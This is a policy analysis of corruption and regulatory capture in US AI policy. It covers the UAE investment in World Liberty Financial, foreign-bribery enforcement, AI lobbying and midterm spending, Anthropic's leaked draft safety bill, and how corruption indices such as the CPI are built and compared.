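### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

World Liberty Financial is a crypto company that Trump's three sons co-founded. It has close ties to Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal found undisclosed corporate documents showing that a firm associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan bought 49% of World Liberty for $500 million shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Tahnoon is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the controlling shareholder of G42, an Emirati AI company.

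In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the UAE buy large numbers of advanced American AI chips. House Oversight Democrats (2026) put the total at 500,000. ABC News reported that shortly before the deal was announced, MGX, an investment firm that Tahnoon chairs, said it would use World Liberty's digital token to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance.

Several Democratic senators allege corruption. Chris Van Hollen wrote that "foreign countries are bribing our president". Trump denies any role. According to Basis Desk's *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role* (2026), he said in a November interview that he knows "nothing" about the company. World Liberty has also denied that Trump or Witkoff took part in the sale, or that the sale had anything to do with chips.

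The documents, as reported, show who bought the stake and when. The chip approval is also public, but there is no evidence that anyone exchanged one for the other. The timing is suspicious, and so is the secrecy, since an ordinary investor would have less reason to hide such a large purchase. But the administration wanted to sell more chips abroad generally and scrapped the Biden-era limits for most countries that same month. Saudi Arabia also reached a chip agreement during Trump's visit to the Gulf, without any reported stake in World Liberty. The Saudi case favours the innocent explanation, but only weakly, because the Trump family's business had Saudi partners too.

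If investigators did find an agreement, a chip approval would probably count as an official act under *McDonnell*, and a payment to a family company can count as a bribe. But in *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity for official acts and barred much of the private evidence about those acts that a bribery case would normally use. The Constitution separately forbids federal officeholders from accepting payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Courts have never settled how that applies to a president's businesses, and the Supreme Court dismissed the cases from Trump's first term as moot after he left office.

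Congress could find out more. Poddar (2026) writes in *Congress probes $500M UAE investment in Trump-linked crypto firm* that World Liberty "must" give Representative Ro Khanna its records by 1 March 2026, but Khanna was in the minority and could not issue a subpoena on his own. House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators asked whether the committee that screens foreign investments for security risks would review the purchase. IBTimes UK was still reporting renewed scrutiny in late November, in *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

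When Democrats take over both chambers in January, their committee chairs will be able to demand documents. The most useful would be messages about the sale from January 2025 and export officials' advice before the approval. If career staff had recommended the same chip sales before anyone knew about the investment, the allegation would look much weaker.

### Chip smuggling

Smuggling cases show what export controls are meant to prevent, but they usually involve evasion rather than corruption. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to send at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China and other places without licences. Prosecutors described false paperwork and relabelled chips but did not accuse any official of taking a bribe.

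On the same day, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China. A lawful policy change can therefore affect how many controlled chips reach China far more than a smuggling ring does. A smuggling case is evidence of corruption only if an inspector or licensing officer took money to let the shipment through.

### Foreign-bribery enforcement since 2025

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act bans American companies, among others, from bribing foreign officials. It would apply to a chip seller that bribed a foreign ministry to win a contract, or a cloud company that bribed an official abroad to get a data-centre permit. The 2023 Foreign Extortion Prevention Act lets US prosecutors charge the foreign official as well. Neither act covers payments from a foreign government to an American official, which fall under ordinary bribery law.

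In February 2025, Trump paused most enforcement of the older act for 180 days, citing American competitiveness. The Justice Department issued new guidelines in June and resumed enforcement. Nicodemus reports in Compliance Week that the department had closed half of its existing foreign-bribery cases by then. The law firm Paul, Weiss counted at least four early terminations of deferred prosecution agreements, under which a company avoids trial by meeting conditions over several years. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which brings civil cases under the act, started none in 2025 or in the first half of 2026, according to Arnold & Porter. *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy* (Carrier and Carothers, 2026) concludes that the administration is erasing gains that earlier presidents made.

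In May 2026 the department moved to drop charges against businessmen from India's Adani Group over an alleged $250 million in bribes for solar-energy contracts. The group had called the accusations baseless. The department told the court that prosecuting foreigners for conduct abroad was difficult, and that the case had no effect on American companies, did not involve national security and "was not egregious". It did not say the men were innocent. Building data centres also involves power contracts of this kind, so the department's reasoning could easily extend to AI.

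The absence of charges is weaker evidence of honesty than it was before 2025, but enforcement hasn't stopped. In February 2026, a jury convicted a former coal executive of bribing Egyptian officials. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports a guilty plea over aircraft-maintenance contracts in Latin America. The consul's case in November was the first under the 2023 act.

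Bribery remains illegal during a pause in enforcement, and a change of government can restore enforcement as well as end it. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a company that pays a bribe in 2026 could face a different administration's prosecutors in 2030. Warren has proposed extending the limit to ten years.

### What corruption does to regulation

Most of the statistical evidence comes from environmental policy, which resembles AI policy in that rules impose costs on a few companies to protect many people. In *Political Instability, Corruption and Policy Formation*, Fredriksson and Svensson (2003) developed a theory of how corruption and political instability together affect the strictness of environmental rules, and tested it against data. They found that corruption weakens rules, but that this effect disappears as instability increases. Instability weakens rules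 where corruption is low and strengthens them where it is high.

A simple equation shows the pattern, with S for strictness, C for corruption and I for instability:

S = constant − aC − bI + cCI

Here a, b and c are positive. One more unit of corruption (C) changes strictness by −a + cI, where I is instability. This effect is negative in a stable country and approaches zero as instability rises. One more unit of instability changes strictness by −b + cC, which becomes positive once corruption is high enough.

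The likely reason is that instability makes bribery a worse investment. If a weak testing rule would save an AI company $100 million a year, and the company expects the rule to last ten years, it could pay up to $1 billion for it, ignoring interest. If the company expects a new government to tighten the rule after two years, it could sensibly pay at most $200 million. Adding separate estimates of the dangers from corruption and from political turnover may therefore count some of the risk twice.

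This reasoning fits rules better than licences. A new government can tighten a testing rule, but it can't easily recover chips that have already left the country. An approaching election does little to reduce what a buyer would pay for immediate delivery, and may even make the buyer hurry. Political instability also covers more than regular elections, so the result may not apply well to a country where power passes peacefully between parties.

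Fredriksson, Neumayer and Ujhelyi (2007), in *Kyoto protocol cooperation*, studied when 170 countries ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country ratifies in a given period if it has not already done so. More activity by environmental lobby groups made ratification more likely, and the effect was larger in more corrupt countries. A corruptible government may be more responsive to whoever lobbies it, including people with a good cause.

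Expecting the same for AI safety treaties would be risky. Most countries had no binding emissions target under Kyoto, so ratifying required little of them, and the study measured only whether countries joined, not whether they complied. The companies that an AI treaty would restrict can also outspend most campaigners. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI developers and major investors to political groups before the 2026 midterms, though some of those donors favour regulation.

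*Revisiting the impact of political corruption on environmental policies* (Xin, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared corruption, scored from 0 to 1, with the strictness of environmental policy, scored from 0 to 6, in 40 countries from 1990 to 2020. With all controls included, a rise of 0.1 in corruption went with a fall of about 0.21 in strictness, against an average strictness score of 1.96. The same rise went with a fall of about 0.63 in developed countries and 0.08 in developing ones. The researchers had expected the opposite pattern and suggest that corruption in rich countries takes subtler forms, such as regulatory capture.

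The size of the estimated effect is not reliable enough to use in a forecast about AI, though its direction agrees with most earlier research. The estimate varied about fourfold depending on which controls the researchers included. The paper also reports a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.35 for corruption, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Those figures are possible only if practically every value is exactly 0 or 1. A continuous index would not produce such values, so either the table or the data probably contains an error.

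### Whether bribery matters in US AI policy

In their 2024 study of regulatory capture, Wei and colleagues set bribes aside in a footnote as less relevant to the United States. This has held up in a narrow sense, since neither the World Liberty affair nor the Sacks affair had led to a bribery charge by late November 2026. But the lack of charges is weak evidence that bribery is less relevant, because the Supreme Court has narrowed the offence and the federal prosecutors who would bring a case answer to the president.

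The footnote seems a less reliable guide to what an assessor should check. Wei and colleagues list 15 ways industry influences policy, and none is an official's own investments. Their framework also concerns pressure from companies, while Tahnoon is both a foreign security official and the controlling shareholder of an AI company. Anyone relying on a US commitment to restrict chips should find out what the officials who can waive the restriction and their families own, and who has recently bought a share of it.

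## Telling regulatory capture from ordinary lobbying

Companies lobby on nearly every law that affects them, and officials often need to hear from them. An AI developer knows how long a safety test takes and which safeguards users can easily get around, and a regulator who never asked would probably write worse rules. Lobbying becomes regulatory capture only if it succeeds and the resulting policy goes against the public interest. The two can look identical because the same lobbyist may hand the same clause to the same congressional aide in either case, so counting meetings or dollars cannot distinguish them.

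### The channels of influence

Wei and colleagues drew their 15 mechanisms of influence largely from research on other industries, then asked AI policy experts which mattered most. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and civil society. Experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and remedies policymakers consider, in 15 interviews. For example, a developer might persuade policymakers to regulate the hospitals and banks that use a model instead of the company that built it. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews. Experts described industry influence on academics in ten interviews and companies choosing which facts to give officials in nine.

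Agenda-setting is probably also the hardest of these to document. If an official deletes a clause after a meeting, someone can compare the two drafts, but there are no drafts to compare if nobody ever writes a rule for developers because everyone has come to think of AI safety as the users' problem.

Interviews are a reasonable way to learn about private meetings, but they record what experts believe. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts worried about industry influence but did not think companies had captured US AI policy. Companies also had little regulation to capture at the time, since no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in operation in the US, Britain or the EU.

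Birhane and colleagues were far more alarmed two years later, and urged policymakers to treat capture by AI companies and governments as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common kinds involved shaping public debate and getting around existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their count depends heavily on which articles they read. They took 25 from a collection that experts had assembled on this subject, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and at first they listed exactly the same mechanisms for only 21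 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

Some of the 27 mechanisms, such as exaggerating what a technology can do or breaking a privacy law, may not change any policy. They can be serious wrongs without being regulatory capture as defined here. The list is still a good guide to where to look for capture, but the figure of 249 is weak evidence of how much of AI policy companies have captured.

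### What AI companies spend on lobbying

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the US watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

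Older technology companies still spend more individually. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any large technology firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years, according to Financial Times figures reported in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that 11 companies and their trade associations spent $20 million from January to March. These counts overlap and cover different companies, so their sum would be meaningless.

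Much of the growth comes from young companies building a permanent presence in Washington, which most industries do once Congress starts writing laws about them. The totals also don't show what the companies asked for, so a dollar Anthropic spends supporting a testing requirement looks the same in a lobbying report as a dollar another company spends opposing it. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less keen on it in private.

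### How AI-funded candidates fared in the midterms

In 2026 AI companies and investors also spent heavily on congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, which are US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The Campaign Legal Center's September total of more than $180 million counts donations to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports $79 million in spending on races for 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the gap is money the groups had not spent.

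Two networks account for much of the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

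The amounts in the table come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI-funded spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Alex Bores, and about $15 million from Public First for him | Bores came second |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from Leading the Future's affiliates for Darline Graham, a Republican (White counts $4.1 million) | Graham lost |
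| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers, a Republican | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in the Republican primary | Marques won the nomination but lost the seat |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary, then $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules | Buckhout won the nomination but lost the seat |

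The New York primary was by far the most expensive of these contests. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and Leading the Future targeted him as a warning to other politicians. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future, which makes it hard to say that he lost because of the group's spending.

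White counted 12 competitive races with AI or crypto super PAC spending that had been called by the morning after the election, and the super PACs' side had lost nine of them. The super PACs can still claim high success rates because they also back candidates who are almost certain to win. In a later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that candidates backed by Fairshake, the main crypto network, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only ten of the 18 that were competitive.

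The losses don't show that the money had no effect. Many of the losing candidates were Republicans, who might have lost by more without it. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of their success to anger about data centres. The super PACs seem to have judged that AI money had become a liability. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

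Donors can also gain influence over a member of Congress without winning a close race for them. White thinks donations to safe candidates buy or reward loyalty, and that much of the crypto groups' power comes from lawmakers' fear of becoming a target. That fear is probably weaker after November. Loyalty is harder to judge, because a member who takes the money and votes with the donor may have already agreed with the donor.

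### What a donation buys

One experiment avoids this problem for access, though not for votes. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment run with a political group that was seeking meetings with 191 congressional offices about a bill. Everyone who would attend had given money to political campaigns. The researchers told a randomly chosen set of offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that the visitors were constituents.

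The member of Congress or the chief of staff met the group in 2.4% of cases when the office expected constituents, and in 12.5% when it expected donors. On a broader measure that included other senior staff, access was three to four times as common for donors. Because offices were told at random to expect either constituents or donors, the mention of donations very probably caused the difference, rather than the visitors' views or importance.

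The top-level figures rest on only about a dozen meetings, and the group approached members of one party about one bill. Kalla and Broockman also measured only who got a meeting, so they did not show that any vote changed. The result probably understates what a large super PAC donor can expect, since these visitors were ordinary people. It may matter less for the AI companies themselves, which could get meetings without donating. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub.

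### Whether AI companies want strict rules or weak ones

Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will seek regulation. A few companies that could each gain millions from a rule will work harder for it than members of the public, who each lose a few dollars, will work against it. A government can help those companies greatly by keeping out competitors, and an AI licensing law could do this. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales, but 40% at one with $50 million.

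Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules can win support from people with no money at stake. Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. In AI policy, people who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists and a dominant developer would be the bootlegger. Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) discusses this worry about safety regulation. A rule can still be worth having even if a dominant developer profits from it.

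Companies may instead want weak rules or none. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared this outcome, and only three mentioned companies using regulation against competitors. One of them argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another said that AI developers had no profitable business to protect yet, an argument that was stronger in early 2024 than it is now. By September 2026, the Campaign Legal Center valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each.

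A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies want the law to require what they already do. Such a law would cost them little and force their competitors to catch up. The companies would appear to support regulation while opposing anything stricter than their current practice.

The provisions a company supports can help tell these motives apart. A company trying to keep out competitors should favour high fixed costs and oppose exemptions for small developers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic endorsed, does not fit this well because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It fits the staffer's suggestion better, because it makes large developers publish their safety policies, which Anthropic was already doing. But a company that sincerely wanted safety rules might also adopt them first and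 then ask for a law, so this evidence cannot settle Anthropic's motives.

People on opposite sides of AI politics accuse each other of capture, but they usually mean different things by it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was harming start-ups. He meant strict rules that protect a large company. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, sees the opposite danger. He told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is an exaggeration given what Public First spent.

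Birhane and colleagues list "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without doing much about it, as a mechanism of capture. They also count the argument that regulation stifles innovation as a narrative used to justify capture. Together, these categories could cover almost anything an AI company says about regulation. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies and investors who allege capture when the charge suits their own interests. An accusation of capture is therefore weak evidence unless it identifies a policy that changed and explains how the industry changed it.

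### Carpenter's standard of proof

Daniel Carpenter sets out what such an explanation needs in "Detecting and Measuring Capture", his chapter in the book he edited with Moss. His standard works as a procedure with three steps:

1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that others can challenge.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant to bring about this change, and that its actions plausibly caused a good part of it.

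Suppose a statute requires an agency to prevent AI models from helping people make biological weapons. The agency's scientists recommend 60 days of testing before each release, but the final rule requires only ten. The statute defines the public interest here, and the scientists' advice is evidence that ten days is too short. If emails showed that developers asked for ten days and the agency gave way without any new technical evidence, the case for regulatory capture would be strong. If the emails showed instead that a new testing method had made 60 days unnecessary, the developers' request would have been ordinary lobbying, and useful to the agency.

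The first step is unusually hard in AI policy because experts disagree about what regulation should achieve. Those consulted by Wei and colleagues named 14 different goals. Preventing harm was the most widely shared, but the goals also included innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. An assessor who counts only safety will see capture in any relaxed deadline, while one who counts only innovation will see it in any licensing rule. Naming the goal at the start at least shows readers where the disagreement lies.

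The second step depends on what the assessor compares the policy with. A final rule may be weaker than the first draft but stronger than the law it replaces. The draft is a fair comparison only if there is reason to think it was right, such as the scientists' advice in the example. Otherwise, a regulator that started with an extreme proposal and then softened it could look captured.

The third step is to rule out other explanations. Carpenter's earlier article *Protection without Capture* (2004) shows that a drug regulator may approve established companies' products faster even if nobody has captured it, because it knows more about those companies. An AI regulator might likewise clear a model faster when it has watched the developer run tests for years. Policy can also change in the industry's favor for practical reasons. The EU's decision to postpone parts of its AI Act pleased many companies,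 but the technical standards were also late.

All three steps have to hold, so moderate doubts about each add up. If an assessor is 80% confident in each step, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of capture is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. This helps explain why so many accusations of capture sound convincing but remain unproven. Companies keep most of the relevant records private, so an accusation's failure to meet Carpenter's standard is much weaker evidence of innocence than it might seem.

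### Public comments as a route to capture

US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before deciding. Some scholars worry that companies use this process for information capture, gaining influence by submitting more technical material than regulators or other groups can handle. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines whether public comments on AI fit this description.

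Researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared citations across types of commenter. After adjusting for length, comments from universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

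The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Only 38 commenters accounted for 55% of self-citations, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

A company that can explain its position to an official in person may not need to cite much in a public comment. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may be leaving the legal citations to them. Counting citations also misses unsourced technical claims, which can be just as hard for a small agency to check.

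Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the proposals they studied had not led to regulation. They cite earlier research that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields. They also cite Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which studied 854 federal rules and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text. An agency may therefore discuss a company's comment at length mainly to protect itself in court. Someone looking for capture should compare the proposed and final rules before drawing strong conclusions from who commented.

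### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

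Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess the developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds would have to report it within 72 hours. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

Much of the criticism came from people who want strong safety rules and had often seen Anthropic as an ally. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before Congress. He argues that the draft might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now, and that passing it could use up the chance for a stronger law. In his view, Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Bores also criticized the draft,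 although a network with significant backing from Anthropic had spent about $15 million supporting him.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the bill reflected the company's Advanced AI Framework, which it had been promoting openly since June. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer explanation from Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, that the company had shared the draft with a few offices, and that the draft did not contain everything it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz accepts that a draft need not be a company's ideal, but objects that this one asked for far too little even as a starting point for negotiation.

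Anthropic has since said it will rewrite part of the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The draft's casualty and damage figures match those in California's SB 53, so they are not obviously a sign of bad faith. But SB 53 uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for and report on, whereas the draft uses them to limit when the government can act. The word "imminent" may matter more than either figure. Suppose tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to be trying. The danger is foreseeable, but a developer could argue in court that it is not imminent until someone starts.

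Carpenter's first step requires a standard of public interest, and there is no general federal AI statute to supply one. Preventing mass-casualty accidents and attacks is a reasonable standard because Anthropic and its critics both say they want that. By this standard, the critics have a good case against the blocking provision. Their case against evaluators paid by developers is plausible but less certain. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if no single payment depends on the result. But public companies also pay their financial auditors, and those audits still have some value.

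The second step fails for now, because Congress has not passed the draft bill or adopted its terms. If anything, the debate has since moved the other way. In November, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors called for a federal law that would leave stronger state laws in place. If Congress did pass the draft, the verdict would depend on what it was compared with. The draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but that act is only a proposal. Compared with current law, the draft would add outside evaluations and a duty to report dangers, but could displace state rules and broader federal powers. Hashim's objection is much stronger if the new blocking power would replace those federal powers than if it would add to them.

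Evidence for the third step is fairly good. Anthropic confirmed that it wrote the draft and gave it to congressional offices, so it clearly meant to influence the law. Carpenter's standard does not require the company to have known that its proposal was bad for the public, so sincerity would not be a complete defence. But Anthropic has so far only lobbied for a bill that may be against the public interest, and calling that regulatory capture would be premature without an effect on policy.

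Dated drafts from the congressional offices could change this assessment. If an office had planned a broad power to block models and narrowed it after receiving Anthropic's text, that would support the second and third steps. If the office had already settled on the narrow version, Anthropic's draft would have made little difference. Messages between the company and the offices could show whether staff asked for a politically realistic compromise, as Cimino's account suggests, or whether Anthropic talked them out of something stronger.

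Internal records would help establish Anthropic's motive. Its lawyers may have chosen "imminent" because they thought courts would strike down a broader power, or because a broader power could delay the company's own releases. Neither Congress nor the public is likely to see those records without a subpoena or another leak.

Outsiders can watch what Anthropic does next. A revised bill that let the government act on serious test results before an attack was under way would answer the most important criticism. The company could also support a stronger bill from someone else, even one that delayed its work or cost it money. If it lobbied against such a bill, and Congress then passed something close to the leaked text, the critics would have most of the evidence they need to show capture.

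## Indicators of corruption and capture, and what they miss

The drafts and emails that could settle a case like Anthropic's rarely become public, so assessors often rely on published indicators instead. Country indices are easy to find, but they cover the whole public sector, from traffic police to ministers, while an AI commitment may depend on a few dozen officials in one agency. Figures about that agency, such as its staffing and enforcement record, are more relevant, but they change for many reasons besides corruption or capture.

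### How the country indices work

The best-known index is the Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI), which Transparency International publishes every year. It scores countries from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean), using 13 sources that record the views of country experts and businesspeople. According to the *Corruption Perceptions Index Technical Methodology Note* (2025), Transparency International converts each source's ratings to a common scale with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 20, the values for 2012, to keep scores comparable over time. A country one standard deviation above a source's average therefore gets 65 from that source. A country's CPI score is the unweighted average of its converted ratings, and a country needs ratings from at least three sources to receive a score.

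The standard error shows how uncertain that average is:

SE = √((N − n) / (N − 1)) × σ / √n

Here N is the number of sources in the index (13), n is the number that rate the country, and σ is the standard deviation of those ratings. Nine sources rate the United States, and their ratings have a standard deviation of about 13.7. Dividing by √9 gives 4.6, and multiplying by the first factor, √(4/12) or 0.58, gives a standard error of 2.6. The 90% range is the score plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.

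Transparency International added a finite population correction to the standard errors of its Corruption Perceptions Index in 2018, after Saisana and Saltelli (2013) audited the index for the European Commission and judged the earlier standard errors too large. Statisticians use this correction when a sample covers much of a small population. Applying it here treats the index's 13 sources as all the evidence there could be. A country rated by all 13 sources would have a standard error of zero, however much they disagreed, so the published errors are probably too small.

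The World Bank's Control of Corruption indicator draws on a wider pool of sources, including household surveys. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that treats each source as a noisy signal of the true level and gives more weight to more precise sources. A source's precision is 1/σ², where σ is now the typical size of that source's error. Its weight is its precision divided by one plus the sum of all the sources' precisions.

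Suppose two sources rate a country, with typical errors of 0.5 and 1. Their precisions are 4 and 1, so their weights are 4/6 and 1/6. The remaining sixth goes to the world average, so the model pulls a country with few sources towards it. The standard error is 1/√6, or about 0.41.

Most scores fall between −2.5 and 2.5, and higher is better. Since December 2025 the World Bank has also published them on a scale from 0 to 100. The margin of error depends on which sources cover a country, so two countries covered by the same sources get the same margin, even if the sources' ratings are close together for one country and far apart for the other.

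V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based in Sweden, asks country experts directly. One question, given in QoG's *Executive corruption index*, is how routinely members of the executive grant favours for bribes or other material inducements, and how often they steal public funds. A statistical model adjusts for differences in how strict and reliable the experts are, and V-Dem publishes a range around each estimate. The scale runs from 0 (least corrupt) to 1 (most corrupt), the opposite direction from the other two.

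Our World in Data's *Political corruption index* (2025) lists the four parts of V-Dem's overall index, which cover the executive, the legislature, the courts and the wider public sector. The parts are often more useful than the total because, for example, executive corruption matters most for a chip export licence and legislative corruption for a pending bill. Our World in Data also warns that experts can be biased by media narratives or their own politics.

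The CPI scores below come from Transparency International's *CPI 2025 Ranking Table*, which also shows V-Dem's index reversed and converted to the CPI's scale. The World Bank estimates come from the *Control of Corruption* and *G20* pages on HistorySaid, a site that republishes such data. HistorySaid labels the estimates 2025, but the World Bank's own series ends in 2024, so they need checking against the official file before use.

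| Country | CPI 2025 (standard error) | Control of Corruption | V-Dem on the CPI's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 77 (1.85) | 1.63 | 74 |
| United Kingdom | 70 (1.58) | 1.40 | 72 |
| United Arab Emirates | 69 (2.25) | 1.14 | 68 |
| France | 66 (1.83) | 1.22 | 72 |
| United States | 64 (2.64) | 1.07 | 72 |
| China | 43 (1.30) | 0.21 | 37 |

All three columns rank China as the most corrupt of the six and Germany as the least, but they are not independent. The World Bank and Transparency International both use V-Dem's index as an input, along with ratings from the PRS Group, the World Justice Project and the World Economic Forum, so the indices agree partly because they count the same opinions more than once.

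V-Dem's overall index also barely distinguishes between rich democracies. Denmark leads the CPI with a score of 89, which is 25 points above the United States, but its V-Dem figure of 75 is only three points above the American one.

### Comparing the United States with the United Arab Emirates

The UAE scores five points higher than the United States on the CPI. To see whether the gap means anything, an assessor can combine the two standard errors by squaring them, adding them and taking the square root:

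√(2.64² + 2.25²) = 3.47

The UAE scores 5 points higher than the United States on the Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI), but the combined standard error is 3.47 points. The 90% confidence interval for the difference therefore runs from about −0.7 to 10.7 and includes zero, so the CPI does not show that the UAE's public sector is less corrupt than America's.

Seven sources rate both the UAE and the United States. Three rate the UAE higher, three rate the United States higher and one rates them equal. The UAE's average lead is only two points, but the sources disagree widely. IMD's survey of executives gives the UAE 87 and the United States 51, while S&P Global's analysts give them 59 and 85. Businesspeople and risk analysts may have different kinds of corruption in mind, and averaging their scores hides that difference.

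Much of the rest of the gap comes from one source, the Political and Economic Risk Consultancy, which gives the United States 37 and does not rate the UAE. Jiang and colleagues dropped this source from the World Bank's indicators in 2025 because its designers intended it for in-depth country assessments, not for comparing countries. Without it, the US score would be about 68, one point below the UAE's.

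The United States and the United Kingdom are harder to compare because whether Britain's six-point lead is significant depends on the test. The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests, as a rule of thumb, ignoring a difference if the two 90% ranges overlap. The American range is about 59.7 to 68.3 and the British one 67.4 to 72.6, so by this rule the gap is not significant. But the rule is too strict, as Global Anticorruption Blog's *More on CPI changes over time or not* (2014) implied in calling such comparisons only a rough first cut. For this pair, the rule requires a gap of 6.9 points, while combining the standard errors requires only 5.1, so by the second method Britain's lead is significant.

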